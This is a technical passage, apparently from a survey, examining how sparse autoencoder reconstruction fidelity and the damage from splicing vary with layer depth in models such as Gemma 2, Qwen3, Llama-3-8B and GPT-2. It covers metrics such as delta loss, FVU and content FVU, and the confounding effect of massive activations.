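The Qwen3 results also conflict with the Gemma 2 results on which site's SAEs do the most damage. In Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found higher delta loss for residual-stream SAEs than for SAEs on attention or MLP outputs. In Qwen3-1.7B, the attention-output SAEs tend to do the most damage.

Each team's explanation is hard to reconcile with the other team's data. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that a single block adds only a small part of the residual stream, but that should also be true in Qwen3-1.7B. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that attention outputs are more closely tied to context, so errors there have larger effects downstream, but that should also be true in Gemma 2.

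The Gemma Scope and Qwen3 SAEs use slightly different attention sites. The Gemma Scope SAEs take the combined outputs of the attention heads before the block's final linear map, while the Qwen3 SAEs take the result after it. Gemma 2 also normalises each attention block's output before adding it to the residual stream. This removes any error that affects only the output vector's length, so poor reconstructions at this site may harm Gemma 2 less.

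Some of the Qwen3 attention SAEs may simply be worse. At the same L0, those with 65,000 latents preserve the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000, and the wide SAE at layer 2 explains relatively little variance at both L0 levels. Wider SAEs normally reconstruct better, so this looks like a training problem. The team suggests that the wider SAEs split stable features into finer, less consistent pieces. Whatever the cause, a ranking of sites from one model and training recipe does not carry over to another.

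### When splicing improves the loss

Delta loss behaves differently again in diffusion language models. These models start from text in which some or all tokens are masked and predict the masked tokens over several steps. Wang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents on the residual streams of two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and, for comparison, two ordinary left-to-right models, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. They trained all the SAEs on text from the Common Pile, a large public corpus. For the diffusion models, delta loss is the rise in cross-entropy on masked tokens.

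Wang and colleagues found that delta loss is negative in the shallow layers of Dream-7B when L0 is small, which means that replacing the activations with a sparse reconstruction makes the model better at predicting masked tokens. They found the same pattern in LLaDA-8B, but it was absent or much weaker in the autoregressive models. They interpret it as a sign of a favourable trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

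But the effect appears at small L0, where the SAE has the fewest latents to rebuild the activation. As with the negative delta loss that Zeng and colleagues reported, the gain is not extra fidelity. A profile of delta loss would then mix changes with depth in how much of the computation the SAE preserves with changes in how much the model happens to gain from a coarser input. A profile of KL divergence would not have this problem.

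### Activation size, the mean and a fixed L0

Three measurement choices can change a fidelity profile even when the SAEs stay the same. One is whether to divide the error by the size of the activations, which differs greatly between layers. If the activations at one layer are ten times as long as at another, the same relative error produces a hundred times the squared error. A plot of raw squared error against depth would therefore mostly show how long the activations are. FVU avoids this by dividing the squared error by the activation variance at each layer.

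Another choice is whether to subtract the mean. Wang and colleagues compute explained variance as one minus the squared error divided by the average squared length of the activation, without subtracting the mean activation $\bar{x}$. Writing $V$ for the variance, $\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2$, the average squared length is $V + \lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2$, so

$$1 - \mathrm{EV} = \mathrm{FVU} \times \frac{V}{V + \lVert \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

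Explained variance computed without subtracting the mean activation can change with depth even when FVU does not. If an SAE has an FVU of 0.20 at two layers, its explained variance is 80% at a layer where the mean is zero and 95% at a layer where the squared length of the mean is three times the variance. The score rises by 15 points even though the SAE captures the same share of what varies at both layers. Profiles of this score across layers are therefore hard to compare with profiles of FVU, and they are hard to interpret on their own unless the mean makes up the same share of the activation at every layer.

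The remaining option is to hold L0 fixed across layers. Activations at some depths may need more latents than at others, so a fixed L0 can lower measured fidelity at the depths that need more. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the released SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 6 has an FVU of 0.226 with 38 latents active. At layer 22, the FVU is 0.290 with 38 active and 0.248 with 72 active. If error keeps falling at the rate those two points imply, layer 22 would need about 108 active latents to match layer 6's FVU.

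A profile of the same SAEs across layers can reasonably show either fidelity at equal L0 or the L0 needed for equal fidelity. The first suits someone who wants descriptions of the same length at every layer, and the second suits someone who plans to use the reconstructions and needs them all to be good enough. Plotting fidelity against L0 separately for each layer, as Lieberum and colleagues do, gives both.

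### Massive activations

Massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream at a few tokens, cause a larger distortion. Models produce them in early MLP layers and use them for attention sinks, tokens on which attention heads concentrate. A few tokens with massive activations can account for most of the variance at a layer. In the middle layers of many models, most of the variance therefore lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

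*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* splits FVU into the part along PC1 and the part outside it. Let $v_1$ be the unit vector along PC1, $w_1$ its share of the variance, and $P_\perp = I - v_1 v_1^{\top}$ the operation that removes it from a vector. *Content FVU* is the ordinary FVU after this removal:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert P_\perp(x - \hat{x}) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert P_\perp(x - \bar{x}) \rVert^2}.$$

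The errors along PC1 and outside it are at right angles, so their squares add, and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}.$$

SAEs trained on all tokens reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. PC1 contributes less than 0.3% of the total error in the paper's own SAEs. The first term is therefore close to zero, and content FVU is roughly the reported FVU divided by $1 - w_1$. When PC1 holds 99% of the variance, an SAE that fails to explain a third of the remaining variance has a reported FVU of only about 0.003.

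The paper measures this on 200,000 tokens of WikiText-103, using TopK SAEs at the middle layers of nine models. Each SAE has 64 active latents and four times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. Five of the nine models are shown below.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 99.56% | 0.141 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 0.227 |
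| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 0.255 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 0.330 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 0.217 |

The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B is 180 times better than the one for Gemma 2 9B on total FVU, but about 50% worse on content FVU.

PC1's share of the variance also changes with depth, which alone can make the variance explained differ between layers. The paper measures this share at every layer of Pythia-160M. The last column below shows the calculated variance an SAE would explain at each layer if it reconstructed PC1 perfectly and its content FVU were exactly 0.15 throughout the model. The measured content FVU at layer 6 is 0.149.

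| Pythia-160M layer | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained if content FVU is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% | 86.5% |
| 1 | 21.0% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 93.9% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 98.9% |
| 6 | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| 8 | 87.3% | 98.1% |
| 9 | 78.1% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 45.4% | 91.8% |
| 11 | 64.0% | 94.6% |

By construction, the SAEs do equally well at every layer outside PC1. But the error in the last column is about twelve times smaller at layer 3 than at layer 0, which makes SAEs appear to work far better in the middle of the model than at either end. Layer 8, a standard test layer for this model, is among the layers that would look better than they are. In untrained copies of the model, PC1 never holds more than about 5% of the variance, so the effect comes from training, not the architecture.

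Real profiles change shape too. These are the content FVUs of the released SAEs from the first table of this section, in the same order:

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.197 | 0.257 | 0.259 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.236 | 0.282 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.130 | 0.274 | 0.273 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.378 | 0.443 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the middle layer has the best total FVU of the three layers but the worst content FVU. It also has the worst content FVU in the SAEs with 131,072 latents, at both levels of L0. The ratio of content to total FVU implies that PC1 holds about 36% of the variance at layer 21 but only 4% or 5% at layers 9 and 35. In Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, fidelity declines steadily with depth when measured by total FVU, but when measured by content FVU it drops between the early and middle layers and then barely changes. Only Llama-3.1-8B has a similar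 pattern on both measures. In the three Gemma models, then, total FVU overstates fidelity more at the middle layer than at the other two.

### Which tokens to count

Massive activations occur on only a few tokens, so a profile can depend on whether the test includes them. Excluding the first token of each text is enough for some models but does little for others. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowers PC1's share at the middle layer from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% because the model also has massive activations at other positions.

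Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, is an extreme case. Its developers removed activations with extreme norms from the training data but did not state the cutoff. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore tests the SAEs for Qwen3-8B-Base twice, once on all tokens and once without tokens whose norm exceeds five times the median, which are about 0.8% of the total. These SAEs have 65,536 latents, and the release labels them as having 50 active.

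| Layer | FVU, all tokens | FVU, extreme tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.021 | 0.240 |
| 18 | 0.225 | 0.329 |
| 30 | 0.074 | 0.284 |

When all tokens are included, fidelity improves with depth, from worse than predicting the mean to 93% of the variance explained. Removing fewer than 1% of the tokens, without changing the SAEs, makes layer 7 the best of the three layers and layer 18 the worst.

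The filtered column shows how well these SAEs handle the tokens their developers meant them for, but not the full effect of a standard splice, which replaces every position, including the extreme ones. The GPT-2 SAEs trained on filtered activations for the paper reconstruct ordinary tokens about as well as standard SAEs do, but splicing them in at every token gives a loss of 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAEs. Anyone who uses filtered SAEs should leave the extreme activations unchanged and say so when reporting delta loss.

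Context length affects measured fidelity for a similar reason. If massive activations occur mainly near the start of a text, shorter contexts contain proportionally more of them. For a released SAE at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, total FVU rises from 0.024 in 128-token contexts to 0.119 in 2,049-token contexts, while content FVU barely changes, from 0.194 to 0.178. Lieberum and colleagues found a related effect in Gemma 2 9B, where reconstruction error is close to zero for the first few tokens and then rises quickly. Profiles from papers that use different context lengths may therefore differ even for the same SAEs.

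### What content FVU leaves out

PC1 matters to the model's predictions, so a reconstruction that lost it would be a bad one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* replaces the value along PC1 with its average at the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, which raises the loss from 2.58 to 8.44 nats. The same edit in GPT-2 raises the loss from 3.93 to 4.73 nats.

PC1 is worth setting aside because its value often depends very little on what the text says. Replacing that value with its average at each token position, instead of one overall average, gives GPT-2 a loss of 3.933, compared with 3.929 originally, and leaves Llama-3.1-8B's loss unchanged to three decimals. In those models, an SAE gets credit for nearly all of the variance by reproducing a value that token position alone would supply. But in Qwen-2.5-7B the loss is still 4.44 after the same replacement, so PC1's value there depends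 on more than position.

The same experiment shows a weakness in loss recovered as a metric. Zero ablation removes PC1 along with everything else, and in Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the variation along PC1 alone raises the loss by 5.9 nats. Part of the percentage an SAE recovers at such a layer therefore comes from preserving PC1, which is easy to do. This doesn't inflate the score at layers before the massive activations appear, so loss recovered may rise at the layer where they begin.

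Content FVU also cannot replace measuring the model's output. The paper reports delta loss for the same nine middle-layer SAEs. The Pythia-70M SAE has the lowest content FVU, 0.113, but the second-highest delta loss, 0.176 nats. Across the nine models, the rank correlation with delta loss is about −0.1 for total FVU and 0.15 for content FVU. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

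Massive activations may also be relevant to the dip in Qwen3-1.7B. In the related model Qwen-2.5-7B, the MLP at layer 3 writes most of the massive activation. Removing PC1 from that MLP's output raises the loss from 2.58 to 10.11 nats, while removing a random direction has almost no effect. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance jumps from 21% to 93% between layers 1 and 3. If something similar happens in Qwen3-1.7B, an SAE could have high variance explained at layers 2 to 4 while reconstructing the rest of the activation poorly, which could be why this score missed the failure. This would not explain why delta loss improves again at later layers, where massive activations presumably persist. Measuring content FVU at each layer would show whether reconstruction stayed good through the dip.

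### Whether the ranking of methods holds

A change in fidelity with depth doesn't necessarily make it harder to compare methods. As the earlier argument for the test bed showed, the ease of a layer cancels out when two methods are tested on it. But if the difference between the methods changed with depth, that would undermine single-layer comparisons.

In Gemma 2 2B, the ranking of SAEs by width is the same at layers 6, 12 and 22. The residual-stream SAE with 65,536 latents has a lower FVU than the one with 16,384, by 19%, 14% and 17% respectively, and a slightly higher L0. A test at any one of these layers would have favoured the wider SAE by a similar margin. This may not hold at other sites, since the wider attention SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B were less reliable.

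The results are more mixed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which proposes a training method called bypass and compares it with standard training at three layers of Pythia-1.4B. Bypass removes PC1 from the activation before the SAE receives it and adds it back to the reconstruction. The paper measures the spliced loss and reproducibility, which is the share of the 50 most important latents that have a close match in an SAE trained from another random seed.

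| Pythia-1.4B layer | PC1's share of variance | Loss, standard | Loss, bypass | Reproducibility, standard | Reproducibility, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.8% | 3.252 | 3.242 | 14% | 68% |
| 12 | 93.0% | 3.230 | 3.224 | 8% | 92% |
| 23 | 11.1% | 3.671 | 3.670 | 96% | 92% |

Bypass has lower loss than standard training at all three layers, but the gap shrinks from 0.011 nats at layer 3 to 0.0015 at layer 23. Bypass is also far more reproducible at the first two layers, while standard training is slightly ahead at layer 23. These figures come from only two seeds, so the small differences may be chance, but the disappearance of an 84-point lead in reproducibility is unlikely to be. Bypass has little to improve at layer 23 because the problem it corrects hardly exists there.

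There is less evidence on the main SAE designs. Lieberum and colleagues had human raters judge latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs (another design meant to reduce shrinkage) at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, and report little discernible difference between the three. But the raters judged interpretability, not fidelity, and we can't tell from a near tie whether a clear lead at one layer would hold at another. Mendoza-Smith's results, described earlier, are still the best direct comparison of fidelity. The SAEs ranked in the same order at two layers of Pythia-70M and in a different order at the last.

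Scores on tests other than fidelity also change with depth, but in different ways. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs at layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Probing scores improved with depth. Scores for unlearning, which tests whether suppressing latents can remove chosen knowledge from the model, fell to nearly zero at the last layer tested. SAEs from a late layer chosen for its probing results would therefore be almost useless for unlearning.

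The effect of steering, which adds a latent's decoder direction to the activations to change the model's output, also depends on depth. Wang and colleagues score steering by how strongly the chosen concept appears in the text, plus a smaller term for fluency. With 80 latents active, Qwen-2.5-7B scores 0.15 at layer 23, its best layer, and −0.02 at layer 27. Dream-7B's best score is 0.38, at layer 27. Comparing the two models only at layer 27 would show a gap of 0.40, but the gap at layer 23 is 0.09.

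## Why reconstruction error costs more at some layers

A splice can raise a model's loss sharply because the SAE reconstructs the layer's activations poorly, or because later layers turn a small error into a large change in the output. A better SAE would fix poor reconstruction. But where later layers amplify errors, an SAE needs a lower FVU than SAEs at other layers to raise the loss by the same amount, so a high delta loss there reflects the model as much as the SAE.

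### Error size and sensitivity

Let $e = \hat{x} - x$ be the reconstruction error, with the errors at all positions stacked into one long vector. For a small error, the loss after splicing is approximately

$$L(x + e) \approx L(x) + g^{\top} e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} H e,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives.

The linear term usually averages out. The gradient depends on which token comes next, and if we average it over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions $p$, we get exactly zero, because $\sum_v p(v)\,\nabla \log p(v) = \nabla \sum_v p(v) = 0$. So if the model's probabilities roughly match the text, and the error depends only on the preceding text, the linear term adds little to delta loss. The quadratic term remains, and to the same approximation it equals the KL divergence:

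$$\Delta\text{loss} \approx D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\top} F e\big], \qquad F = \sum_v p(v)\, \nabla \log p(v)\, \nabla \log p(v)^{\top}.$$

The matrix $F$, known as the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a movement in each direction.

The SAE that Zeng and colleagues trained on several layers breaks one of these conditions, because their choice of splice layer depends on the next token. The error can then point against the gradient and make the linear term negative. This would explain why, with 64 active latents, their SAE has a delta loss below zero even though its normalised reconstruction error is 0.24, against 0.13 for a TopK SAE, and its KL divergence is more than four times as high. They give a similar explanation, that the SAE discards parts of the activation that don't bear on the prediction and shifts probability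 towards the correct token.

For ordinary SAEs, the approximation separates the two causes of damage. Let $\lambda = \mathbb{E}[e^{\top} F e] / \mathbb{E}\lVert e \rVert^2$ be the model's average sensitivity in the directions where the SAE errs, and let $V$ be the variance of the activations. Then

$$\Delta\text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\, V \times \mathrm{FVU}.$$

Suppose two layers each have a variance of 100 and an FVU of 0.10, so each has a mean squared error of 10. If $\lambda$ is 0.02 at one layer and 0.2 at the other, delta loss is 0.1 nats at the first and 1 nat at the second.

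Sensitivity can also differ between two SAEs at the same layer. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions of the same data can have the same decoder, the same squared error and one active latent per example, yet each preserve some linear readout better than the other. Two dimensions are enough for the proof. If one reconstruction shrinks the first coordinate and the other shrinks the second by the same amount, only the first reconstruction's error affects a later layer that reads only the first coordinate.

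Measured reconstruction error can also be a poor guide to delta loss. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the middle-layer SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B have almost identical delta losses, 0.0805 and 0.0804 nats, although the total FVU is 15 times higher in Gemma. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the bypass method, which restores the first principal component exactly, lowers delta loss from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. That component accounted for less than 0.3% of the squared error under standard training, so a tiny error in a direction to which the model is very sensitive may have caused much of the increase in loss. But bypass also changes what the SAE learns about the rest of the activation, which may explain some of the improvement.

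Researchers can train SAEs so that their errors fall where the model is insensitive to them. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. In a comparison at similar delta loss, these end-to-end SAEs reconstruct the activation's direction much worse than ordinary SAEs, though the ordinary SAEs use many more active latents.

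Sensitivity at a given layer depends on what the later layers do with an error. An error at layer $\ell$ arrives at the next layer as

$$e^{(\ell+1)} \approx e^{(\ell)} + J^{(\ell)} e^{(\ell)},$$

where $J^{(\ell)}$ is the derivative of what layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream. The stream carries the old error forward unchanged, and the layer's response adds to it or cancels part of it. If activations grow with depth, an error that the layers merely carry forward becomes a smaller share of the whole. So an error near the start of a model need not cost more just because many layers follow it. It costs more if those layers respond strongly to it.

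### A bound on the model's loss

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate the two causes. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal splice pretrained SAEs into GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B and derive an upper bound on the original model's risk (its average loss on new text from the same source). The bound relies on the SAE, so it is useful only if the spliced model behaves enough like the original. They call this property faithfulness, but they use the word only for predictive behaviour, so it refers to output fidelity and not to individual latents.

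The derivation requires a bounded loss, but cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the model's prediction is averaged with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, this changes a token's probability from $p$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2K}$. In Llama-3-8B this keeps the loss between about 1 and 18 bits per token. The width of that range is $W = \log_2(1 + K) \approx 16.97$ bits, and a uniform guess also has a loss of about 16.97 bits.

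Call the original model $M$ and the spliced model $S$. The bound then takes three steps.

1. On any text, the loss of $M$ is at most the loss of $S$ plus the absolute difference between the two. Averaging over texts gives $R(M) \le R(S) + \varepsilon$, where $R$ is risk and $\varepsilon$ is the average absolute difference, which they call the reconstruction-loss gap.
2. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run the SAE on 2.24 million calibration tokens and pool every latent that becomes active. Let $S_G$ be the spliced model when the SAE may use only latents from this pool. If a new text needs no other latents, $S$ and $S_G$ are identical. Otherwise their losses differ by at most $W$. If this support mismatch has probability $\eta$, then $R(S) \le R(S_G) + W\eta$.
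3. Together, the two inequalities give

$$R(M) \le R(S_G) + \varepsilon + W\eta.$$

All three terms on the right are averages over text that nobody can measure exactly, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate them on $N$ held-out sequences. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true mean. To make the whole bound hold with probability $1 - \delta$, they add a margin of

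$$W\left(2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2N}}\right).$$

At their 95% confidence level, the margin is 0.75 bits for 10,000 sequences, and it shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. What remains is the large-sample floor, the lowest value the bound can reach with those measurements. For the SAEs at layers 30 and 4 of Llama-3-8B, the floors are

$$\text{layer 30:}\quad 6.206 + 0.915 + 16.97 \times 0.0029 \approx 7.17 \text{ bits},$$

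$$\text{layer 4:}\quad 15.713 + 10.422 + 16.97 \times 0.0090 \approx 26.29 \text{ bits}.$$

A bound above 16.97 bits is vacuous because a uniform guess already achieves that loss. The layer 4 bound even exceeds the largest loss the smoothing allows.

### Llama-3-8B layer by layer

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal repeat the measurement at eight of the model's 32 layers. The original model's smoothed loss is 5.289 bits. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the spliced and original models rank the same token first.

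| Layer | Spliced loss (bits) | Loss gap (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Top-1 agreement | Floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.718 | 10.422 | 12.051 | 0.008 | 26.29 |
| 8 | 15.150 | 9.856 | 11.142 | 0.000 | 25.24 |
| 12 | 12.134 | 6.842 | 7.696 | 0.147 | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.723 | 5.448 | 5.931 | 0.181 | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.733 | 3.450 | 3.868 | 0.362 | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.902 | 2.612 | 2.957 | 0.466 | 10.72 |
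| 28 | 7.841 | 2.560 | 3.055 | 0.496 | 10.55 |
| 30 | 6.208 | 0.915 | 1.112 | 0.670 | 7.17 |

Fidelity also improves with depth on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The original model scores 70.5% on WinoGrande, 80.4% on PIQA and 63.4% on HellaSwag. With the SAE at layer 4, accuracy drops to 50%, 49% and 27%, close to the 50%, 50% and 25% expected from guessing. With the SAE at layer 30, the scores are 61.9%, 76.2% and 58.2%.

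The floor is a lenient test. Splicing almost always makes Llama's predictions worse, so the spliced loss is roughly the original loss plus the gap. The bound adds the gap again, which puts the floor close to $5.29 + 2\varepsilon + W\eta$. If support mismatch is negligible, the bound stays informative until splicing raises the loss by more than about 5.8 bits per token. Layer 20 passes easily, even though the spliced model's top prediction matches the original's only 36% of the time.

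Layer 16 fails by only 0.08 bits. Support mismatch contributes 0.88 bits to its floor, and more calibration text might reduce that. At layer 30, increasing the calibration text from 0.28 to 2.24 million tokens lowered the mismatch rate from 0.247 to 0.003 and barely changed the other two terms. The rate at layer 16 is 0.052, and the layer would pass if it fell below 0.047. Layers 4, 8 and 12 would fail even with more calibration text, because the proxy risk and the gap alone add up to more than 16.97 bits.

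Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also report the smallest sample they tried that made the bound informative at each layer: 450,000 sequences at layer 20, 150,000 at layer 24, 90,000 at layer 28 and 10,000 at layer 30. They started at 10,000 sequences and went up in steps of 20,000, so the true minimums may be lower. In a finer search at layer 30, about 5,000 were enough. These figures are for a stricter version of the bound, which has to hold for every possible pool of the same size. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that ordinary testing on held-out text doesn't require this. Under the simpler bound above, layer 20 would need only about 300 sequences.

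Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that testing Llama directly on 10,000 sequences, without an SAE, bounds its risk at about 5.5 bits. The SAE-based bound is therefore not the best available estimate of the model's risk. The loss gap, which is close to delta loss, provides most of the information for choosing a layer.

### How far the error travels

To find out why the early layers do so badly, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal run a rollout test, which feeds both the original activation and its reconstruction through the next $h$ layers and measures the KL divergence between the resulting distributions. The divergence at $h = 0$ or $1$ mainly reflects the quality of the reconstruction, and growth at larger $h$ reflects how the layers amplify the error.

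At layers 4 and 8, the reconstructions already differ noticeably from the originals, and the divergence grows sharply within one or two layers, exceeding 11 bits by the end of the model. At layers 12, 16 and 20, the divergence starts lower but grows substantially over longer distances. At layers 24, 28 and 30, it starts low and stays nearly flat. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal conclude that late layers have both better local reconstruction and weaker amplification. They argue that if late layers did better only because fewer layers follow them, divergence at short distances would be the same everywhere.

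The divergence from layer 30 stays flat partly because only one layer follows it. Layer 24 is a fairer test because seven layers follow it, and the divergence still grows less over those seven than it does in the first one or two layers after layer 4.

The measure of local quality is less reliable. Comparing distributions in the middle of a model requires turning an intermediate activation into token probabilities, presumably by applying the model's final output step early. That step suits late activations better than early ones, because the model normally applies it only at the end. A difference between layers 4 and 28 at $h = 0$ may therefore come partly from this conversion. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at each layer would measure local quality more directly.

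The test also starts from errors of different sizes at different layers. If the layer 4 reconstruction has already lost something essential, rapid growth in divergence doesn't show that the next layers would amplify a small error. To isolate $\lambda V$, a cleaner test would shrink the error at every layer to the same small fraction of the variance and compare the KL divergence.

GPT-2 small shows much less change with depth. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal test SAEs at layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and find that the curves for the simpler bound stay close together. At layer 6, restricting the model to the SAE's pool of latents raises the loss by only about 0.2 bits, from 7.189 to 7.385. They take this as evidence that the Llama profile isn't universal and depends largely on how the model and its SAEs were trained.

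### Llama's layers or these SAEs?

Agreement of 0.8% at layer 4 and 0.0% at layer 8 means the spliced model has almost completely stopped working. Its loss at layer 4 is only about one bit lower than that of a uniform guess. In a small case study, the model with the layer 12 SAE predicts an exclamation mark for two unrelated logic puzzles. Failures this large could come from a mismatch between the SAEs and the test, and the experimental details suggest several possible mismatches.

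The Llama SAEs come from EleutherAI's *sae llama 3 8b 32x*, a set trained on the residual stream with text from RedPajama, an open corpus. These TopK SAEs normally keep 192 latents active, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep only the 64 largest to compare models at equal sparsity. The decoder therefore has to reconstruct activations from a third as many latents as in training. The SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma-2B are L1 SAEs with no fixed number of active latents, so a limit of 64 may remove much less from them.

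The limit clearly matters at layer 30, where the stricter bound becomes informative after about 774,000 sequences with 16 latents, 61,000 with 32, 5,000 with 64 and 1,000 with 128. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal varied the limit for Llama only at that layer and never set it to 192, so we can't tell from their results whether the early layers would still fail with the SAEs as EleutherAI trained them.

An SAE with 64 active latents can reconstruct a Llama layer with little increase in loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained one for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, and measured a delta loss of 0.089 nats, or 0.13 bits. Splicing at layer 16 in the Llama-3-8B experiment raises the loss by 5.4 bits, about 40 times as much. Differences in the texts and model versions are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Smoothing can't explain it either, because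 mixing in a uniform guess makes differences in loss smaller.

Other Llama SAEs support a milder version of the claim about local error, that early layers may well be somewhat harder to reconstruct. *Less is Enough* (2026) trained SAEs at layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that reconstruction loss was consistently highest at layer 8, which the paper takes as a sign that early activations are harder to compress. The Llama Scope SAEs also had an FVU about a tenth higher at layer 6 than at layer 16, but a difference of that size would not by itself reduce a working model to guessing.

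Another possible cause is the first token, which has massive activations in Llama models and serves as an attention sink. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal split their text into sequences of 32 tokens and don't mention treating the first token differently. If the splice replaces that token's activation and the SAE, limited to 64 latents, reconstructs it poorly, the error affects every later position.

This would produce much of the observed pattern. Damage would appear within a layer or two of the splice, as soon as attention heads depended on the missing activation. Deeper splices would also do less damage, since a splice at layer 4 leaves 27 layers that depend on the first token and a splice at layer 30 leaves one. The short sequences alone are a less likely cause, because the Llama-3.1-8B measurement with the low delta loss also used short texts, with about 70 predictions per sequence on average.

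Layer numbering is also worth checking, because the commit history of EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x* (2024) includes a July 2024 fix for an off-by-one error in the layer names. Anyone who used an older copy, or counted layers differently, would have spliced each SAE into the layer next to the one it was trained on. There is no sign that the error affected the 2026 experiment, which took place well after the fix.

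For now, the Llama profile is good evidence that these SAEs, limited to 64 latents, fail at early layers, but weak evidence that Llama's early layers amplify small errors. Rerunning the layer 4 and layer 8 splices with 192 latents, and separately with the first token left unchanged, would resolve most of this uncertainty without new training.

### Errors compared with random errors of the same size

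Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, tested sensitivity more directly in 2024. For each activation in GPT-2 small, he measured the distance between the activation and its SAE reconstruction, then moved the activation the same distance in a random direction. The two errors are the same size, so any difference in their effects comes from their direction. At every layer, the SAE's error raised KL divergence and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random one.

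He ruled out shrinkage as an explanation for the gap. He also ruled out errors that build up across positions, because the SAE's error still did more than twice the damage when he replaced the activation at only one token. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was lower, between 0.9 and 1.7.

In terms of the expansion above, a random error of length $s$ in an activation with $n$ entries costs about $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/n$ on average, where $\mathrm{tr}(F)/n$ is the model's sensitivity averaged over all directions. If the errors are small, Gurnee's ratio is therefore

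$$\frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{tr}(F)/n},$$

and a ratio of 3 means that the SAE's errors lie in directions three times as sensitive as average.

Comparing SAE error with error in a random direction may make SAEs look worse than they are. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model's output presumably depends most on those directions. A random direction mostly moves the activation in ways that never occur, which may have little effect on the output. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tried a fairer comparison. They drew pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between the two vectors as the direction of the error. In another version, they used the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the text.

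Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap when they used his random directions. With their own baselines, the damage was generally much closer to the SAE's, and at layer 6 it nearly matched the SAE's at every L0 they tried. The match varied considerably between layers, and they didn't explain why. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) later described the gap as disappearing under such a baseline, but the layer-by-layer results don't support a claim that strong.

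This changes the interpretation of Gurnee's result more than its practical importance. SAE errors at layer 6 seem to be about as harmful as ordinary differences between activations, as one would expect if the SAE leaves out some real content. But the errors change the output by the same amount as before, so a researcher who estimated the damage from FVU and random noise would still underestimate it by a factor of two or more.

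*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gradually moves one activation towards a target activation and records where the model's response changes most sharply. Moving towards the target's SAE reconstruction gives almost the same result as moving towards the target itself, but the sharp change comes slightly later, which the paper attributes to lost information.

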